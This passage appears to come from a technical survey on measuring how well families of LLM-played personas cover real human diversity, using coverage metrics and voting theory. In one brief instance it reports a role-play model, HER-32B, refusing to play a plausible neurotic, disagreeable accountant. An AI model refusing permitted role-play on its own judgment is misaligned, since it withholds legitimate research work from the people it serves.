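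The second measure, local intrinsic dimension, estimates in how many independent ways the personas near a given point differ. If they all lie along a line, doubling the distance from that point takes in about twice as many of them. On a flat surface it takes in four times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times as many. The usual estimate uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to a persona's $k$ nearest neighbours:

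$$\widehat{m}=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the estimated dimension is about 1.5. For neighbours at 4.5, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5, it is about 22, because neighbours in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far away. A researcher averages the estimate over all the personas.

High dimension can also inflate coverage. If 2,058 people answered 44 questions, and their answers were independent and normally distributed, a *single* persona that gave the average answer to every question would cover roughly nine in ten of them with $k=5$. This is because, in so many dimensions, most people are closer to the average than to their fifth-nearest neighbour. With 14 questions, the same persona would cover about 1%. A high coverage score in a space with hundreds of survey items or embedding coordinates may therefore come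 from the number of dimensions rather than from the variety of the personas. Real answers are correlated, which reduces the problem. A simple test is to compute the coverage of one perfectly average persona and publish it next to the family's.

A low dimension can also indicate a weakness in the personas. A family that varies in only a few ways may still come close to many people, but it will probably lose many of those matches when the radius shrinks. Neither measure is a target, though, because clumps do no harm if the family also reaches the people between them, and a persona that answers at random raises the family's dimension without representing anyone.

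### Eight models and 1,144 personas

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used all three measures in *The Chameleon's Limit*, the most thorough study of this kind. They combined 26 attributes, such as age, religion, occupation, hobbies and the Big Five personality traits, into 2,000 random profiles. Human screeners removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual but possible ones. Eight models each played the remaining 1,144 personas. Every persona answered the 44 questions of the Big Five Inventory, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times. The researchers compared the personas' inventory answers with those of 2,058 Americans, using $k=5$.

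The third column of the table applies the formula for $E[\text{coverage}]$ to each score. The last column shows the gap, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), between personas told they are high on a trait and personas told they are low on it.

| Model | Coverage | Random people who would cover as much | Intrinsic dimension | Gap between "high" and "low" personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 780 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
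| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 470 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 370 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 280 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 250 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 210 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 73 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 26 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

(An earlier version of the paper also had Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71 and MiniMax-M2 at 0.55, and put HER-32B at 0.49.)

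The human sample has an intrinsic dimension of 14.4, about twice that of the model with the highest coverage. Its Hopkins statistic is 0.57, which is close to random scatter. Five models scored between 0.68 and 0.72, which indicates clumping, and CoSER-Llama-8B scored 0.91. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions, so most of its personas were almost the same.

MiniMax-M2-Her shows why no single measure is enough. Its Hopkins statistic was a perfect 0.50 and its dimension was higher than the human sample's, so without the coverage figure it would look like the best model in the study. Much of its variety was probably noise. When each persona introduced itself three times, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and emotional tone.

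#### Exaggerated traits

The researchers also measured how well each model followed its instructions by correlating the trait levels they had assigned with the personas' scores. Every model with a correlation above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6 standard deviations between its "high" and "low" personas. In research on people, a gap of 2 standard deviations counts as very large.

These gaps arise partly because the profiles assign high and low levels directly. They also reflect sameness within each group more than distance between the groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, two averages can differ by at most 4 points, so a gap of 13.7 standard deviations requires a typical standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. All the "highly extraverted" personas gave nearly the same answers, whatever their age, job or religion.

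This may explain the low dimension too. The profiles contain five personality labels, and most of the models produced families with a dimension of about five. A model that answers from the five labels and ignores the other attributes would produce this result. If so, better descriptions of each person may fix the problem, because a coarse label such as "high extraversion" leaves out most of what distinguishes one extravert from another.

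#### Training models to play characters

The study could compare three role-play models with the models they were trained from, and coverage was lower after training in each case. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B, lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. The same kind of training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and a further round of reinforcement learning, which produced HER-32B, lowered it to 0.38.

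These results are a reason not to assume that a role-play model makes a good starting model, but they don't show that fine-tuning generally narrows a family. Nobody trained these models to resemble survey respondents, and the earlier studies that trained models on people's survey answers found that variety and accuracy improved with enough data. The effect also depended on the task. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used a wider range of answers than any other model, but that range doesn't measure coverage because no people had judged those dilemmas.

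Role-play training may also lead a model to treat some real kinds of people as implausible. HER-32B refused to play one accountant partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness seemed a poor fit for a stable accounting career. The researchers had deliberately kept such profiles because neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist.

#### How far to trust the coverage scores

Xiao and colleagues list the human sample's own coverage as 1.00 because they compare the sample with itself, so every person has a match at distance zero. By the formula above, 1,144 new people from the same population would score about 0.89. Qwen3-4B's 0.80 is much closer to this human level than to 1.00, but most of the other models are still far below it.

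Even 0.89 may be too high a standard for this design. That figure is based on the assumption that the 1,144 profiles are a random sample of the reference population, but the researchers built them from lists of attributes. The profiles also come from several countries, while the reference sample is American. Even a perfectly accurate persona of a Nigerian grandmother might cover none of the 2,058 Americans. The researchers argue that their estimate of collapse is conservative because the world's population is more varied and so harder to cover. They could be right, but a worldwide sample would also include people who resemble the foreign personas, so the scores could move in either direction.

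All eight models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training caused the narrowness. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with post-trained ones. As persona descriptions grew more detailed, the distance between the personas' internal representations shrank by about 35% in the base version of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 59% in the post-trained version. In a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, it shrank by 29% and 55%, respectively.

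Post-training thus seems to make the problem worse, but not to be its only cause. However, this study measured distances between personas, not between personas and people, and personas can move closer together while covering more people. In the post-trained Qwen model, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that personas described only by age and gender were 14.4 apart on average, while those with the richest descriptions were 5.9 apart, so longer profiles evidently don't guarantee variety.

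### Comparing models with people held out of the sample

Holding some people out fixes the problem of a human score of 1.00. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) randomly splits its human data into two halves. One half is the reference sample, and the other is scored against it in place of the model's responses. The model produces exactly as many responses as there are people in the held-out half, so that half's coverage shows what an equal number of people would achieve.

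The three writing tasks were listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. None of these tasks measures values, and the models were given the same prompt repeatedly, without personas. But the method would work equally well for replies to "I'm struggling with a loss."

1. An embedding model turned every response into a list of numbers, and principal component analysis, fitted only on the reference half, reduced each list to the components that explained 90% of the variance.
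2. For each person in the reference half, the researchers found the distance to the 15th-nearest other person. The median of these distances became the radius for everybody, which avoids the problem of the isolated person at 9.
3. They computed coverage and the in-support rate for each model and for the held-out people.
4. They repeated all of this for 50 random splits and averaged the results.

Each half had 2,000 responses for the rope and fan fiction tasks and 500 for the word lists. The researchers tested five models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at two temperatures.

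| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| **Coverage, held-out people** | **0.889** | **0.894** | **0.885** |
| In-support rate, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| In-support rate, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
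| **In-support rate, held-out people** | **0.900** | **0.930** | **0.899** |

On all three tasks, every model covered less than the held-out people did, at both temperatures. About one in ten human responses fell outside the range of the other half of the human sample, so people's own in-support rate was about 90%. A family with a rate of 100% may be avoiding the unusual positions that some people hold, so its higher rate doesn't show that it is more humanlike.

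The higher temperature more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks. But raising the temperature is a poor way to increase a persona family's coverage, because it makes each persona less consistent.

#### Misses at the edges

Yang and colleagues also ranked the human responses from most central to most isolated and examined the most isolated 30%. People cover these responses less well, and the models fall much further behind people on them. The table shows the model with the highest coverage on each task.

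| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses: best model | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.553 |
| All responses: held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Outer three-tenths: best model | 0.274 | 0.153 | 0.256 |
| Outer three-tenths: held-out people | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.620 |

On the word lists, the best model covered 74% as much as people did overall, but only 24% as much at the edges. A persona study should make both comparisons, because overall coverage can be fairly high even when the personas miss almost everyone with unusual values.

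Reading the human responses that the model missed can show what they have in common. In the fan fiction, 89% of the covered human passages named an established Harry Potter character, compared with 60% of the uncovered ones. The uncovered passages also more often introduced outsiders or used sentence fragments. Some of the difference arises because the human passages were written for other fans, while the models received a one-line request for a complete short story.

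#### Whether a match is a real match

Distance in an embedding only approximates similarity, so the researchers had two people and two language models judge 600 pairs of responses without knowing which counted as covered. For the rope task, the judges found 77% of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. The fan fiction matches were much weaker, with 32% of covered pairs clearly sharing an event, compared with 11% of uncovered pairs.

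The size of the gap also depends on the radius. With the median radius, models covered 53% as much of the fan fiction as people did. This fell to 36% with the radius at the 25th percentile of the neighbour distances and rose to 82% at the 90th. The models trailed people at every radius, so only the direction of the result is robust. When the researchers gave each response its own radius instead, held-out people covered almost 100% of the word lists and the fan fiction. Naeem and colleagues' formula predicts this ceiling, giving an expected score of 99.997% for two equal samples and $k=15$.

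#### Pooling models

Combining several models helped little. Yang and colleagues mixed equal shares of responses from all ten combinations of model and temperature, keeping the total number of responses the same. The mixture beat the best single combination only on the word lists, by 0.010, and was 0.061 worse on the rope task. When they kept all the responses, ten times as many as the held-out people supplied, the pool still covered only 79–89% as much as people did. OvertonBench's eight models overlapped similarly. Switching to another starting model may still help if the first one is weak, but a developer shouldn't expect different models to cover what the others miss.

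### Why more personas helped in one study and not in another

Making more personas may not fill the gaps that 1,144 leave. Xiao and colleagues computed their measures for random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas and concluded that sampling more personas from one model doesn't fix the collapse. By contrast, Paglieri and colleagues found that 100 personas from their evolved generator covered more of the human range than 100 drawn at random from a demographic dataset.

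Extra personas increase coverage only if they land near people the family doesn't already cover. Random profiles, like random prompts, mostly land where earlier ones did, especially if the model turns many different descriptions into the same few characters. Suppose one random profile in 10,000 lands near a certain person. A family of 1,144 random profiles has an 11% chance of covering that person, and doubling the family raises the chance to only 20%. A search aimed at that person, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, has a 63% chance of covering them within 100 attempts.

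The two studies differ in other ways too. For example, they used different models and reference samples, and only Paglieri and colleagues' generators had the scales in advance. But a third study suggests the same conclusion. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) evolved programs that write personas for simulated customers, and scored them against real conversations on 19 features of communication style, such as message length and how often a customer pushes back. Its coverage measure averages the distance from each person to the nearest persona and from each persona to the nearest person, then converts the result to a score from 0 to 1.

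| Source of the simulated retail customers | Coverage score |
|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.046 |
| Ten personas from a single request | 0.100 |
| Persona program before evolution | 0.017 |
| Persona program after evolution | 0.602 |
| Real people | 0.614 |

Persona prompts alone achieved almost nothing here, while the search nearly reached the human level. Some improvement was expected because the search was rewarded for this score, though the final test used new tasks. Communication style may also be easier to adjust than values. In a combined test on airline and retail customers, the evolved personas outscored people by 0.657 to 0.623. They can score higher without being more humanlike because a deliberately placed family can cover a sample more efficiently than the same number of people picked at random. The held-out baseline is therefore a reference point that personas can exceed.

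Like fine-tuning, a search guided by human data must not use data from people in the reference sample. A study that uses such a search therefore needs three separate groups of people for the search, the reference sample and the human baseline.

### What to report

A coverage figure also needs an interval, but the most convenient one, the spread between splits of the data, can mislead. Yang and colleagues point out that their 50 splits reshuffle the same responses, so the spread measures how much the result depends on the split, not how much it would change with new people.

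For a fixed family and a fixed radius, each person is either covered or not, so the ordinary confidence interval for a percentage works. If a family covers 520 of 1,000 randomly sampled people, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%. With the same coverage in a sample of 100, it would run from about 42% to 62%. If the radius comes from the sample, researchers often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the old one with replacement. But a person who is drawn twice becomes their own nearest neighbour at distance zero, which shrinks the radii. The simplest solution is to compute the radii once, before resampling. When the method for making personas involves chance, the study should also make the whole family several times, because an interval based on one family leaves out the variation between families.

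The last column of this checklist continues the made-up example of the 21 personas that passed every check.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | The rule, its source and the results at a smaller and a larger radius | 1.0, the typical distance between one person's answers on two occasions; coverage is 31% at 0.7 and 70% at 1.4 |
| Sample sizes | The number of people, personas and repeated answers, and who the people are | 1,000 adults from one country, 21 personas, five runs each |
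| Coverage | The share of people covered, with an interval | 52% (49–55%) |
| Human baseline | The coverage of an equal number of held-out people, averaged over many draws | 21 people cover 44% |
| Average persona | The coverage of one persona that gives the average answer to everything | 9% |
| In-support rate | The rate for personas and for held-out people | 95% and 91% |
| Clustering and dimension | Both measures, for personas and for an equal number of people | Hopkins 0.66 and 0.56; dimension 5 and 8 |
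| Edges | Coverage of the most isolated three-tenths of people, with the human baseline | 17%, compared with 20% for 21 people |
| Repeats | The range of coverage when the same method makes the family again | 48–54% over five families |
| People left out | What the uncovered people have in common, from their own answers | Many are devout and put personal success first |

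## Testing a menu of personas with voting theory

A family may need 21 personas to cover half of a sample, but few users will try 21 chatbots to find one they like, so a developer will usually offer a short menu of perhaps five. Choosing this menu is like holding an election where the personas are candidates, the users are voters, and a menu of $k$ personas is a committee with $k$ seats. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has tests for whether a committee leaves out a group large enough to deserve a seat. These tests use people's own choices between personas, so they don't require a value space or a matching distance.

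### Four standards for a menu

Suppose 100 users share a menu of four personas. If 25 of them all want the same persona, they make up a quarter of the users and have a fair claim to a quarter of the menu, or one persona. Offering the four most popular personas can violate that claim. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that under this rule, if 51% of voters approve of the same $k$ candidates and everyone else approves of different ones, the majority wins all $k$ seats.

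*Justified representation* is a minimum standard for a menu of personas. Let $W$ be a menu of $k$ personas offered to $n$ users, and let $A_i$ be the set of personas that user $i$ approves of. The menu fails if the users in some group $S$ of at least $n/k$ all approve of the same persona, but none of them approves of any persona in $W$. The table compares this standard with three others, using 100 users and a menu of four personas.

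| Standard | What the menu must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified representation | Include something for at least one member of any group of $n/k$ users who approve of the same persona | The menu fails if 25 users approve of a chaplain persona and of nothing on the menu |
| Extended justified representation | For any group of $\ell n/k$ users who approve of the same $\ell$ personas, include at least $\ell$ that some member approves of | If 50 users approve of the same two chaplains, at least one of the 50 must approve of two personas on the menu |
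| Chamberlin–Courant rule | Maximise total satisfaction, counting only each user's favourite on the menu | A user who rates the four personas 2, 3, 9 and 1 adds 9 to the total |
| Local stability | Leave off no persona that more than $1/k$ of users prefer to everything on the menu | The menu fails if 30 users prefer the chaplain to all four |

The Chamberlin–Courant rule is the voting rule closest to coverage. If users only approve or disapprove of each persona, it picks the menu that gives the most users at least one persona they approve of. If we count a user as approving of any persona within the matching distance, this menu has the highest coverage.

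A menu chosen this way also satisfies justified representation. Suppose it didn't, and 25 users all approved of the missing chaplain and of nothing on the menu. The four personas would then serve at most 75 users, so at least one of them would be the only suitable persona for at most 18 users. Replacing it with the chaplain would lose at most 18 users and gain 25, so the original menu can't have served the most users. Finding the best menu can take a computer too long when the pool is large. A simpler method repeatedly adds the persona that the largest number of unserved users approve of, and the resulting menu also always satisfies justified representation.

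Extended justified representation can conflict with coverage. Suppose 76 users approve of personas a, b and c, 12 approve only of d, and 12 only of e. The four-persona menu {a, b, d, e} gives every user a persona they approve of. But the 76 users are more than three-quarters of the total, and the formal definition in *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) entitles such a group to three places. The menu must then contain a, b and c, which leaves room for only one of d and e. This standard makes sense for a parliament, where extra seats bring extra votes, or for users who switch between personas, but someone who settles on one persona gains little from having three to choose from.

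A committee that meets the extended standard always exists, and according to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023), a computer can find one efficiently. But local stability can be impossible when preferences are circular, as Aziz, Elkind and colleagues showed when they introduced it in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017).

In one version of their example, 26 users need a menu of seven personas from a pool of eleven. Any four users make up 15% of the total, which is above the limit of one-seventh (14%). Four users rank a first and b second, and another four do the reverse. The other 18 users form three sets of six, each with its own three favourite personas, x, y and z. In each set, two users rank them x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. If x is the only one of the three on the menu, four of the six users prefer z to everything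 on it. Each set therefore needs two places, which leaves one place for a and b. The four users who rank the missing one first prefer it to everything on the menu.

### A menu that leaves out 40% of users

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies local stability to rankings of language models. It focuses on LMArena, a website where visitors vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better reply. LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, giving each AI model a single quality score. The same approach works for personas and has the same weakness.

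In their example, 60% of users rank six options in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The last column below adds a Chamberlin–Courant score, which is the average number of points users get for their favorite option on the menu. A user's first choice earns 5 points, and each lower rank earns one point less, down to 0.

| Menu | Users who prefer the same omitted option to the whole menu | Limit ($1/k$) | Locally stable? | Average score |
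|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 40% | 33.3% | No | 3.8 |
| {a, b, f} | 0% | 33.3% | Yes | 5.0 |
| {a, b} | 40% | 50% | Yes | 3.4 |
| {a, f} | 0% | 50% | Yes | 5.0 |

The menu {a, b, c} fails because 40% of users prefer f to everything on it, and 40% exceeds one-third. Replacing c with f gives everyone their first choice.

With only two places, {a, b} passes the local stability test because the limit rises to 50%, even though it offers 40% of users only the two options they like least. The menu {a, f} would give everybody their favourite. Both menus pass, but {a, f} has the better Chamberlin–Courant score.

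A stricter limit helps only a little. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues also consider a limit of $1/(k+1)$, under which {a, b} would fail because 40% exceeds one-third, but it would pass again if the minority were 30% of users. A stable menu can also leave out many small groups. Suppose ten groups, each 10% of users, want ten different personas, and each ranks only its own favourite above a menu of five that contains none of the ten. The original limit for a menu of five is 20% and no objection exceeds 10%, so the menu is stable even though nobody gets their first choice. Local stability protects large groups that want the same persona, which is much weaker than covering everyone.

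### Why one comparison per user isn't enough

Haghtalab and colleagues also constructed a second population with the same results for every pair of options. For example, 60% of users prefer a to b in both populations, and 60% prefer a to f. But the second population consists of ten groups with different rankings, and every user's first choice is a, b or c. The menu {a, b, c} therefore suits the second population perfectly but fails the first. The Bradley–Terry model gives both populations the same ranking because it uses only the totals for each pair.

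Those totals limit how large a dissatisfied group can be. If 40% prefer f to a, 40% prefer f to b and 40% prefer f to c, then at most 40% prefer f to all three. The actual share is 40% in the first population and zero in the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, found the same limit when they tried to make one model's answers reflect the size of each preference group. They could work out which group sizes were consistent with the comparisons, but not which were correct. To find out whether the same people reject a, b and c, researchers have to ask each person about more than one pair.

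The algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues does this. It adapts a method that needed everybody's complete ranking, and it fills the menu in rounds.

1. Divide the $k$ places between the rounds, with about half in the first, a quarter in the second, and so on.
2. For the users who are not yet satisfied, compute a *stable lottery*, a random way of drawing a small menu to fill this round's $k_t$ places. For any persona, the chance that a random user prefers it to everything on the drawn menu must be at most about $1/k_t$. Such a lottery exists even when no single menu is stable.
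3. Ask a sample of these users for the comparisons needed to judge each small menu in the lottery. A small menu satisfies a user if, at least a quarter of the time, their favourite on it is as good as their favourite on a randomly drawn one. Keep the small menu that satisfies the most users.
4. Add it to the final menu, set aside the users it satisfies, and repeat with the rest.

If we ignore rounding and sampling error, a short calculation gives the guarantee. Each round leaves at most a quarter of its users unsatisfied, so at most $(1/4)^{t-1}$ of all users reach round $t$, which has $k_t=k/2^t$ places. If a satisfied user still prefers some outside persona, they also prefer it to at least a quarter of the menus in the lottery. By the definition of the lottery, at most $4/k_t$ of the round's users can be in this position. Over all rounds, the share of users who prefer any one outside persona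 to the final menu is at most

$$\sum_{t\ge1}\Big(\frac14\Big)^{t-1}\frac{4\cdot2^t}{k}=\frac{16}{k}.$$

Local stability requires $1/k$, so the guarantee is 16 times weaker. Sampling error raises the factor to about 19 or 39 at the two accuracy settings the paper gives. For a menu of 16 personas or fewer, $16/k$ is at least 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out, and the support for using the algorithm on short menus comes from experiments.

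The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to $k$. In one run with $k=5$ and 20 candidates, 18,540 simulated users made a median of 38 comparisons each, with a maximum of 98. Efficient sorting can rank all 20 candidates with 62 comparisons, so the algorithm saves little effort with a pool this small, but it would save much more with several hundred personas.

The algorithm also assumes that users always answer consistently. The small study of repeated choices described earlier found that real users often don't, so a menu test with them would need to repeat some questions.

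### The test on LMArena data

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users whose rankings were noisy copies of a few central rankings. The rankings followed a Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking. Users who share a central ranking nearly all agree when $\phi=0.1$ and hardly agree at all when $\phi=0.9$.

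In the first test, each population had $k$ groups with randomly chosen central rankings. The algorithm's menus were stable, while the top $k$ of the Bradley–Terry ranking often failed at $\phi=0.1$ and $0.5$. The researchers also tried the simplest method, which takes the top option from each group's central ranking. This worked well when members of a group agreed but failed at $\phi=0.9$, when they disagreed more. A menu with one persona for each demographic group could also fail if people within each group disagree.

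The second test used real votes from LMArena to compute a Bradley–Terry ranking of the site's top 20 models for each of its 20 largest prompt categories. The researchers simulated users around these central rankings, in proportion to the number of votes in each category. The site's standard method, a single Bradley–Terry ranking, failed at $k=4$ and $k=5$ with $\phi=0.1$, and at $k=5$ with $\phi=0.5$. Two ranking versions of the new algorithm were stable for every $k$ and noise level tested. The version that adds one model at a time did slightly better, although it has no strong theoretical guarantee.

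The paper's tables suggest why the standard ranking failed. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories, which supplied 30% of the simulated users, but sixth in the standard ranking. With little noise, nearly 30% of users preferred it to all of the top four or five models, which exceeds the limits of 25% for four models and 20% for five. The ranking passes at $k=3$, where the limit is 33%, and at $k=6$, where the menu includes the preview version.

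However, these users were hardly neglected. Their second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro in one category and ChatGPT-4o in the other, and the standard ranking put those two models first and second. Local stability does not account for how much better the missing option would be, so a menu can fail even when the objectors have their second choice, and {a, b} can pass even though it gives 40% of users only their last two choices.

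The researchers had to simulate all the users in this test because the algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, which it can't do with votes that people have already cast. Prompt categories are also a rough substitute for groups of users, since the same person may ask for help with code and with a poem. The test shows that a standard ranking can fail when preferences differ as much as they do between LMArena's categories, but it is still unknown how often it fails for actual users.

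### Nobody can vote for a persona that doesn't exist

These tests compare a menu only with other personas in the pool, which is their main weakness. Suppose a developer has 20 personas, all secular, and 30 of 100 users want religious comfort. A menu of five can be locally stable, because those 30 users may have no strong preference for any of the 15 omitted personas. It can also satisfy justified representation, because no persona in the pool has the approval of all 30. The Chamberlin–Courant rule will only find the best menu of secular personas.

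A developer could also pass by using a smaller pool. If the pool contains only five personas, a menu of all five is automatically locally stable, because there is no persona outside the menu for anyone to prefer. Adding personas to the pool can only make it harder for a given menu to stay stable. A stability result therefore means little unless the study also reports how the developer built the pool and how much of the human sample the pool covers.

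The tests so far have the same candidate-set problem as preference surveys. They are *relative*, because they measure whether users would prefer something else from a list. Two methods can identify wishes that the list doesn't meet.

#### Asking for an absolute rating

The first remedy is to ask users how well their favourite persona on the menu serves them, using a scale with fixed meanings. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) provide a good model in *Generative Social Choice*. They asked people how well a statement captured their views, with seven options from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The middle option was "well", which left three options above it to separate people who broadly agreed with a statement from those who felt it described them precisely.

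For personas, each user could try the menu on a few of their own messages and then rate their favourite. The study would report the share of users who chose "well" or better, with the cutoff fixed in advance. In the example with 20 secular personas, this share might be only 70%, even though the menu passed every relative test.

The two kinds of test lead to different repairs.

| | No large group prefers an omitted persona | A large group prefers an omitted persona |
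|---|---|---|
| **Nearly everyone is satisfied** | Keep the menu | Consider a swap, but expect a small gain |
| **Many people are dissatisfied** | Look for new personas outside the pool | Swap in the omitted persona, then ask again |

A low rating can be ambiguous, though. Someone may rate every persona "very poorly" because they don't want comfort from a machine, or because they want a persona that nobody has made. A follow-up question about what the menu lacks can distinguish the two.

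#### Creating the persona a group would want

The second remedy is to add candidates to the pool during the test. Fish and colleagues developed a method for this called generative social choice. They wanted to summarise public opinion in a few statements, and allowed every possible statement to be a candidate. Their method uses two operations. A *discriminative query* predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A *generative query* takes a set of people and a number $r$, and produces the statement whose $r$-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

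With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process works as follows.

1. Ask for the statement that at least 20 of the people would rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the list, and predict everyone's rating of it.
3. Remove the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
4. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has five statements.

If both operations work perfectly, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means the people can be assigned to the statements in equal numbers so that no group of 20 has a complaint. A group has a complaint if all 20 would give some other statement at least a certain rating, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. The other statement can be one that nobody has written yet, so the guarantee covers candidates outside the pool, unlike the earlier tests.

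Real language models make mistakes, so Fish and colleagues tested both operations with GPT-4o. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, and it ordered 86.7% of rating pairs correctly. It was poor at finding people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used clustering for that step and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

The researchers then ran the whole process on abortion policy. One sample of 100 US residents described their views, and the process produced five statements. A second sample of 100 rated these statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. In the second sample, 84 people felt their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an option below "well".

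Much of this success may not depend on the voting theory. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three chose an option below "well". The largest group with a complaint had five members for the list made with voting theory and nine for the simpler list. Both groups are well below 20, but the researchers could only check each list against the five statements on the other list.

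For a persona menu, the generative query would have a model write a persona for a group of dissatisfied users. Suppose 1,000 people try a menu of five personas from a pool of 21. At most 12% prefer any one omitted persona to everything on the menu, so the menu passes the test, which has a 20% limit. But 420 people rate their favourite below "well". The developer groups these people by what they say is missing and has a model write a new persona for each group. One of the new personas is devout and plain-spoken, and 230 people prefer it to everything on the menu. Once this persona is added to the pool, the same menu fails because 23% is over the limit.

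Writing a persona is harder than writing a statement, because the starting model also has to be able to play it. A model might describe a devout, plain-spoken adviser well but give the usual gentle, secular reply when it acts as one. People should rate the new persona's replies rather than its description, and the persona should pass the same checks across formats as the other personas. If the model can't play the role, the family's reach has a gap that no choice of menu can fix.

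Fish and colleagues also propose a safeguard against model errors. Participants vote on each other's statements, and the organisers accept the generated list only if none of those statements reveals a group with a complaint. In a persona study, people could write their preferred reply to one of their own messages, and others could compare it with the menu's replies.

The equal group sizes in balanced justified representation are less useful for a menu of personas. They make sense for a summary of public opinion, where giving half of the space to 10% of people would mislead readers. On a menu, one persona can serve 90% of users without taking anything from the other 10%.

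#### How much prediction errors matter

In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up to the original paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how the model's mistakes affect the guarantee. Suppose the predicted ratings are off by at most $\beta$ levels, and a generated statement gets at least a share $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best one would have, at a level of support up to $\delta$ lower. If statements can't vary in length, the guarantee then rules out complaints only from groups that are $1/\gamma$ times the usual size and whose members all rate their assigned statement more than $2\beta+\delta$ levels below one they could have had.

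With $\beta=1$, $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the group must be 25% larger than usual and more than three levels worse off. On a seven-point scale, this permits serious neglect. The researchers proved that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below $2\beta+\delta$ with equally inaccurate predictions. GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 doesn't mean that $\beta$ is about 1, because $\beta$ is the *largest* error.

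The practical system, PROSE, produced lists that scored higher than those from four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and one public consultation. However, a separate GPT-4o prompt did the scoring, and its predictions correlated only weakly with the predictions PROSE used to build the lists, so the result still needs checking against real people's ratings.

#### New combinations of priorities

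Adding new candidates can make fair representation possible when no selection from the existing ones is fair. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to represent many rankings with a few. This applies to personas if each person and persona ranks a set of values by importance.

With two personas, one of their conditions is that if at least half of the people rank a value in their top three, at least one persona must too. The same applies to first place, the top two and so on. In their example, four people rank six values, and any two of the four share a feature that the others lack. For instance, the first two people put the same value first, while the other two put a different value first. If the developer copies any two people's rankings, the personas lack the feature shared by the other two people. But the developer can satisfy the condition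 by copying one person's ranking and composing a new one for the second persona. Halpern and colleagues prove that new rankings can always satisfy the condition, for any number of people and personas. They also show that the personas can't always preserve, for every pair of values, how many people rank one above the other.

### Choosing simulated people for each question

Another approach replaces the fixed menu with a new selection for every question. In simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, a language model answers a contentious question by querying simulations of individual people and combining their answers into one reply. Querying thousands of simulations each time would be slow and expensive, so Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, studied how to choose $k$ of them fairly.

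Their method represents people's preferences and the simulated answers as points in the same space, where a person prefers answers closer to their own point. The fairness condition, mPJR+, applies to any group of at least $\ell n/k$ people who all lie within some distance of an unselected answer. It requires at least $\ell$ of the selected answers to each lie within that same distance of at least one member of the group.

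An algorithm that resembles an auction satisfies this condition. To choose $k=10$ answers for 1,000 people, it gives each person one unit of money and prices every answer at 100 units. A circle grows around each answer at the same rate. When the people inside a circle have 100 units between them, the algorithm selects that answer and collects the 100 units. It stops when it has selected ten answers.

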